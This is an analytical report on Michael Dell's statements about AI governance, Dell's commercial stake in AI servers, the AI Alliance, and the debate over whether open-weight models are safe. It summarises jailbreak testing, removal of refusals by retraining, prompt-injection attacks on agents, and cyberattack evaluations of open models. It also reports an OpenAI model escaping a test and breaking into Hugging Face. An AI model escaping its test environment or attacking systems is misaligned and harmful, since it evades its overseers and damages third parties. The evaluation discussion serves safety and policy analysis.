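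In March 2026 Michael Dell applied a similar view to governments. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had labelled the AI developer Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the government use its Claude model for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When Bloomberg's Ed Ludlow asked Michael Dell about the decision, he first said that he tried not to assess it and that his company provides infrastructure, with controls so that it sells only to authorised users. He then said he did not think a company could "dictate to a sovereign government what it does with its tools", and that this was not "a workable model".

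TechRadar's *I don't think a company can dictate to a sovereign government* notes that Dell did not name Anthropic, but he was answering a question about it. Taken literally, his principle also covers open models released with conditions. Llama 2's licence bans military use, and on his view Meta could not expect a government to obey the ban. A ban would also be harder for Meta to enforce than for Anthropic, because a government that has downloaded the weights doesn't need Meta to keep providing a service.

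In his most recent and firmest statement, which CNBC reported on 13 October 2026, Dell said that AI models needed safeguards and controls, with a role for government. *戴尔CEO：AI需要保障措施和控制，政府应发挥作用* (2026), a summary of the report published the next day by the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that he wanted the developers of AI tools to set clear limits. The summary gives his words in Chinese translation, and it is unclear from it whether he meant limits on what AI may do or on who may use it. He spoke during a public argument that began in September, when Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that the leading AI laboratories were gambling with people's lives.

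He again compared AI to fire, saying that it can heat a house or burn down a village, so people have to control it. In January 2024 he had used fire to explain why he was not very worried. His tone has changed more than his position, since he already wanted guardrails in 2023. But he now gives developers responsibility, after telling McKinsey that technology companies could not answer such questions and Bloomberg that they could not dictate terms to a government. These views are compatible if developers set limits for ordinary users and governments make the rules for everyone, but he has not said this explicitly.

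He does not say in any of these remarks whether open weights make AI more dangerous or safer, but two of his positions bear on the question. He wants countries to be able to put their own beliefs into a model, which is easiest if they can retrain it. He also wants developers to set limits, which a user who can retrain the model may be able to remove.

### What his company gains

AI servers brought in 40% of Dell's revenue in the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year. Michael Dell told Bernstein that the company had a backlog of about $1.6 billion of AI orders at the end of the same quarter three years earlier, and the backlog is now more than 80 times as large.

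Much of this business does not depend on open models. Goldman reported that Dell was supplying servers with tens of thousands of NVIDIA chips for Colossus, the supercomputer of Grok's developer, xAI. Fortune (2025) named OpenAI as another customer. Mistral, which releases many of its models openly, also uses Dell's machines. "You happen to need a lot of our stuff to make it work", Michael Dell told Goldman.

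Dell has a reason to want ordinary companies to run AI themselves. In January 2024 Sacconaghi asked why AI servers were less profitable than other servers. Michael Dell replied that early buyers had a lot of bargaining power and that much of the cost went to one supplier. He expected the company to "capture more value" as sales shifted towards enterprises, which also buy storage, networking and support. Any model that runs on-premises, open or closed, helps with that shift.

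Dell also has a commercial interest in what he says about government. In the Bloomberg interview, he sat next to Darío Gil, an under secretary at the US Department of Energy, and called the federal government "our largest customer". A few minutes later he said that companies cannot dictate to governments. He may well believe this, but he would have had trouble saying the opposite in front of Gil.

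None of this refutes his reasons. A hospital has the same grounds for keeping patient records in its own building whether or not a server maker recommends it, and a country's wish for an AI in its own language does not depend on who sells the hardware. Readers can test such claims against evidence that does not come from him, such as Pan and colleagues' cost figures.

His financial interest doesn't confirm his reasons either. The head of a server company would probably recommend on-premises AI whether or not it was a good idea, so his recommendation is weak evidence that it is. His company has invested heavily in the expectation that customers will buy, which suggests that he believes they will. But that investment isn't evidence about whether open models are safe, because Dell earns the same from a server whatever the model on it does.

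A remark that goes against his business interest would be stronger evidence of his views. The best candidate is his 2023 suggestion of limits on who can buy the most powerful computers, since such limits could reduce the company's sales, but it is known only from one reporter's paraphrase. His even-handedness about open and closed models is weaker evidence because it suits the business. The company sells to developers of both kinds and to the customers who run their models, so it would gain little by favoring one kind over the other.

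## The AI Alliance and the dispute over whether open models are safe

Michael Dell has not said whether releasing model weights makes AI safer, but his company has joined groups that promote open development. The first was the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 organisations. These included Dell Technologies, the chip makers AMD and Intel, Hugging Face, universities such as Yale and the University of Tokyo, and public bodies such as NASA and CERN.

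### What the Alliance set out to do

Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, described the AI Alliance as an apparent attempt to challenge the perceived dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Darío Gil, who then ran IBM's research lab, complained to Weiss that discussion of AI had centred on "a very small number of institutions". IBM and Meta were not among the leaders in closed models, so they had a commercial as well as a scientific reason to promote openness.

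At its launch, the AI Alliance promised safety tests and a catalogue of vetted safety tools. It also planned to support open models for science and for more languages, improve the software for AI chips, teach AI skills and inform policymakers. Members would form working groups on these topics, under a governing board and a technical oversight committee.

The launch text does not require members to release open models, and many members, including Dell, were not known for making models. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the Alliance would help members make progress "whether models are shared openly or not". Both founders, Meta and IBM, have since worked with closed models. Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, and in August IBM (2026) announced a partnership to deploy OpenAI's technology in large companies.

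Dell's Jeff Boudreau went further than Clegg, saying that AI progress of real value to humanity "can only happen with open innovation and in open ecosystems". Michael Dell has not made so strong a claim, and Boudreau's is hard to reconcile with the closed models the company now offers.

### The Alliance since 2023

According to its *Privacy Policy* (2026), the AI Alliance now has two legal bodies, a nonprofit for research and technology and an association for its business members. The association's founding board members came from IBM, Meta, Aitomatic and ServiceNow. The Alliance tells companies considering joining that members' dues fund policy work and advocacy, including some lobbying.

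The AI Alliance's largest current effort is Project Tapestry, launched in April 2026 to build a shared foundation for open and sovereign AI. It reported a first milestone in September and new collaborations with Vietnam and India. Its safety-related work has mostly been on evaluation. It has published GEO-Bench-2, a benchmark for models that work with geographical data; CUBE, which is meant to make benchmarks for AI agents easier to reuse; and advice on testing business applications. These help a company find a model that works, but they are less useful for finding out whether someone could misuse it.

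The Alliance has been more forceful about legislation. California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models adopt plans to prevent catastrophic harm. The Alliance raised concerns in May 2024 and later backed a veto, arguing that the bill would burden open-source developers, limit startups' access to advanced models and make people rely more on proprietary ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

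The AI Alliance (2025) argued against New York's RAISE Act, a bill requiring developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful models. The Alliance said that the developer of an open model cannot do this, because the people who download the model control how it is used. It predicted a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. The state passed the act anyway, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so the prediction is still untested.

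Both the Alliance and critics of open models start from the fact that developers lose control of a model once they release it openly. The Alliance argues that developers should not be responsible for what they cannot control, while critics think the loss of control is a reason to be more careful before release.

Dell seems to have done little in the Alliance beyond joining. It had no seat on the association's founding board, and its only visible contribution to the launch was Boudreau's statement. It has had a similar role in the Open Secure AI Alliance, a separate group that NVIDIA launched in July 2026 to share open cybersecurity tools. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists Dell as a partner and describes contributions from HPE, Hugging Face, IBM and Microsoft, but none from Dell.

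### The case for open weights

Dell took a clearer position on 24 July 2026, when it signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Eight days earlier, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had launched Kimi K3, which was nearly as capable as the best American models, and it planned to release the model with open weights. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter began with 25 signatories, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. They included Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models. Dell signed as a company, so the letter is not evidence of Michael Dell's personal views.

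The signatories wrote that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". One of their reasons is that outsiders can examine an open model and find its faults. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the models in Dell's catalogue. CAISI (2026) ran the model on servers it chose itself and gave it nine tests, two of them not public. DeepSeek's own results had put the model level with American models about two months old, but CAISI found that it was about eight months behind.

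CAISI also tests closed models, sometimes with some of their safeguards switched off, but it needs the developer's cooperation to do so. It can test an open model without anyone's permission. This is an advantage, but a limited one. People can't tell what a model will do just by reading its weights, and if they find a fault, they can publish a corrected version but can't replace the copies that others have already downloaded.

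The signatories also argue that a few closed models would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Open weights let many people use a model, but they do less to spread the ability to make the next one, which takes enormous computing power. All five models that Dell added to its hub in May 2026 came from Chinese developers, so customers who wanted the strongest open models that month still depended on a handful of companies.

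The argument about dependence on a supplier has the best recent evidence. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers could not use them again until 1 July. A company that had already downloaded an open model could not have lost it this way.

A break-in at Hugging Face the following month showed another kind of dependence. The attacker turned out to be an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work, as SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reported. The company then ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. According to NVIDIA, it used GLM 5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and contain the intrusion.

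Supporters of openness can fairly say that closed weights did not prevent this attack and that an open model helped to stop it. But this is one case, and the developer of a closed model could fix part of the problem by loosening restrictions for verified defenders. GLM 5.2 was useful because it did not refuse requests, which would make it just as useful to an attacker.

### The case against

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He was concerned about powerful models that could help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks. He wrote that it is very hard to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and that developers cannot withdraw them.

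The letter's signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also concluded that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute.

A developer can safeguard a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests and by adding separate filters that check its inputs and outputs. Only the trained refusals come with the weights, and users can remove them with further training or other changes. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model with its refusals intact, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse.

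GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious questions about hacking, including when CAISI used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to work step by step on ten tasks in developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models.

Closed models have weak safeguards too. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. But the developer of a closed model may notice the attempts, close the account and improve the filter for everyone, while the developer of an open model usually never learns about them.

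Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from limits on free competitors. Dell and NVIDIA sell the machines that open models run on.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models were far less capable than closed ones, releasing them would add little danger. Several groups have measured the gap.

| Source | Date | What it measured | Gap behind leading closed models |
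|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | October 2025 | Best open models, overall | About 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models, overall | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber skills | 6–7 months |

Figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, differ from CAISI's partly because the two use different tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of mathematics problems, but on CAISI's private programming test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

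To combine such results, CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with this probability:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the values that best fit all the results and converts them to a points scale, on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

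A joint British and American test of Kimi K3 measured such a gap in hacking ability. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

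One success in ten attempts may be enough for a criminal who can keep trying. But the simulated network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so Kimi K3 would probably do worse against a well-defended company.

When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, the gap gives defenders perhaps four to eight months to prepare before an open model has it too. A careful developer of closed models can restrict access to the ability, but this keeps it from attackers only until somebody releases an open model that has it.

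### Whether wide access helps defenders or attackers more

The letter's signatories say defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Amodei doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more, and his main example is biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even if all goes well.

Software should suit defenders better, because a company can fix a flaw and send the correction to everyone, but the correction takes time to arrive. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes published by Firefox's developers into working attacks before users received the update. The fixes gave the model clues to the flaws, and it succeeded for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Attackers did not need the best closed model for this, so a six-month lag behind such models offered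 no protection.

The Hugging Face and Firefox cases support opposite conclusions, and neither shows which effect is larger overall. The answer probably differs by field. Open models seem easier to justify where people can repair the damage quickly, as in much of software, than in fields like biology, where they can't.

Amodei wants governments to require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. Such tests matter more for open models, because the developer cannot withdraw them after release. The signatories support rigorous evaluation but warn against "premature restrictions", and they do not say whether these would include mandatory tests. Michael Dell's call in October for safeguards and a role for government is too general to show which side he would take.

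### What a company takes on when it runs the model itself

Keeping prompts on its own server protects a Dell customer's privacy, but it also prevents the model's developer from noticing misuse. If a bank employee uses the bank's model to write malware, for example, the bank will find out only if it keeps records and somebody checks them.

A developer that serves thousands of customers can also spot a new kind of attack on one of them and protect the rest, while a bank on its own sees only the attacks on itself. This matters most for AI agents that read emails and documents, because an attacker can hide instructions in the text. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a simulated office and found that none of the publicly known attacks of this kind worked on it. When CAISI used software to design new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open models but not as long as the closed American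 ones.

The bank therefore has to decide who may use the model and what the model may access, filter its inputs and outputs, keep logs, and install a better version when one appears. NVIDIA similarly argues that safety depends on permissions, guardrails and logs as well as on the model. Dell's hub offers some tools for this, but its security checks cover files and containers, not how a model behaves. A large bank probably has staff who can do the rest, but a small firm that chose the hub for its easy installation may not.

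Running a closed model on-premises can also prevent its developer from monitoring how it is used. For example, if a customer runs Gemini on a Dell server with no outside connection, Google can't see what the customer does with it. But the customer can't read the weights, so it can't easily retrain the model to drop its refusals.

### Whether Dell's packaging adds to misuse

Dell's packaging of open models probably adds very little to deliberate misuse by outsiders. Anyone can download the same weights from Hugging Face without using Dell's containers or owning a Dell machine. The packaging mainly saves set-up work, which a skilled attacker could do anyway. A less skilled attacker would find it simpler to use a model that somebody else hosts online. Dell also aims its catalogue at companies that have bought expensive servers, which are easier to identify and have more to lose than most criminals.

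Misuse inside a customer's own network is a more likely problem. If a company installs a powerful model in an afternoon without controlling who can use it, a dishonest employee or a hacker who gets in can use it too. Dell could reduce this risk by switching on access controls and logging by default.

The hardware may matter more than the packaging. The largest open models are far too big for a home computer, so anyone who wants to misuse one privately needs a large server. Dell sells those servers, although a criminal could rent one from a cloud company or buy one from a competitor.

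Dell may have its greatest effect on which models become public. Developers have more reason to release weights if a large company helps customers use them, and governments may be slower to restrict releases if that company signs letters defending them. Dell's influence is probably small, since it was only one of 235 signatories and Chinese developers were releasing strong models before it promoted them. But it applies to models that are not yet public, for which a decision to release still makes a difference.
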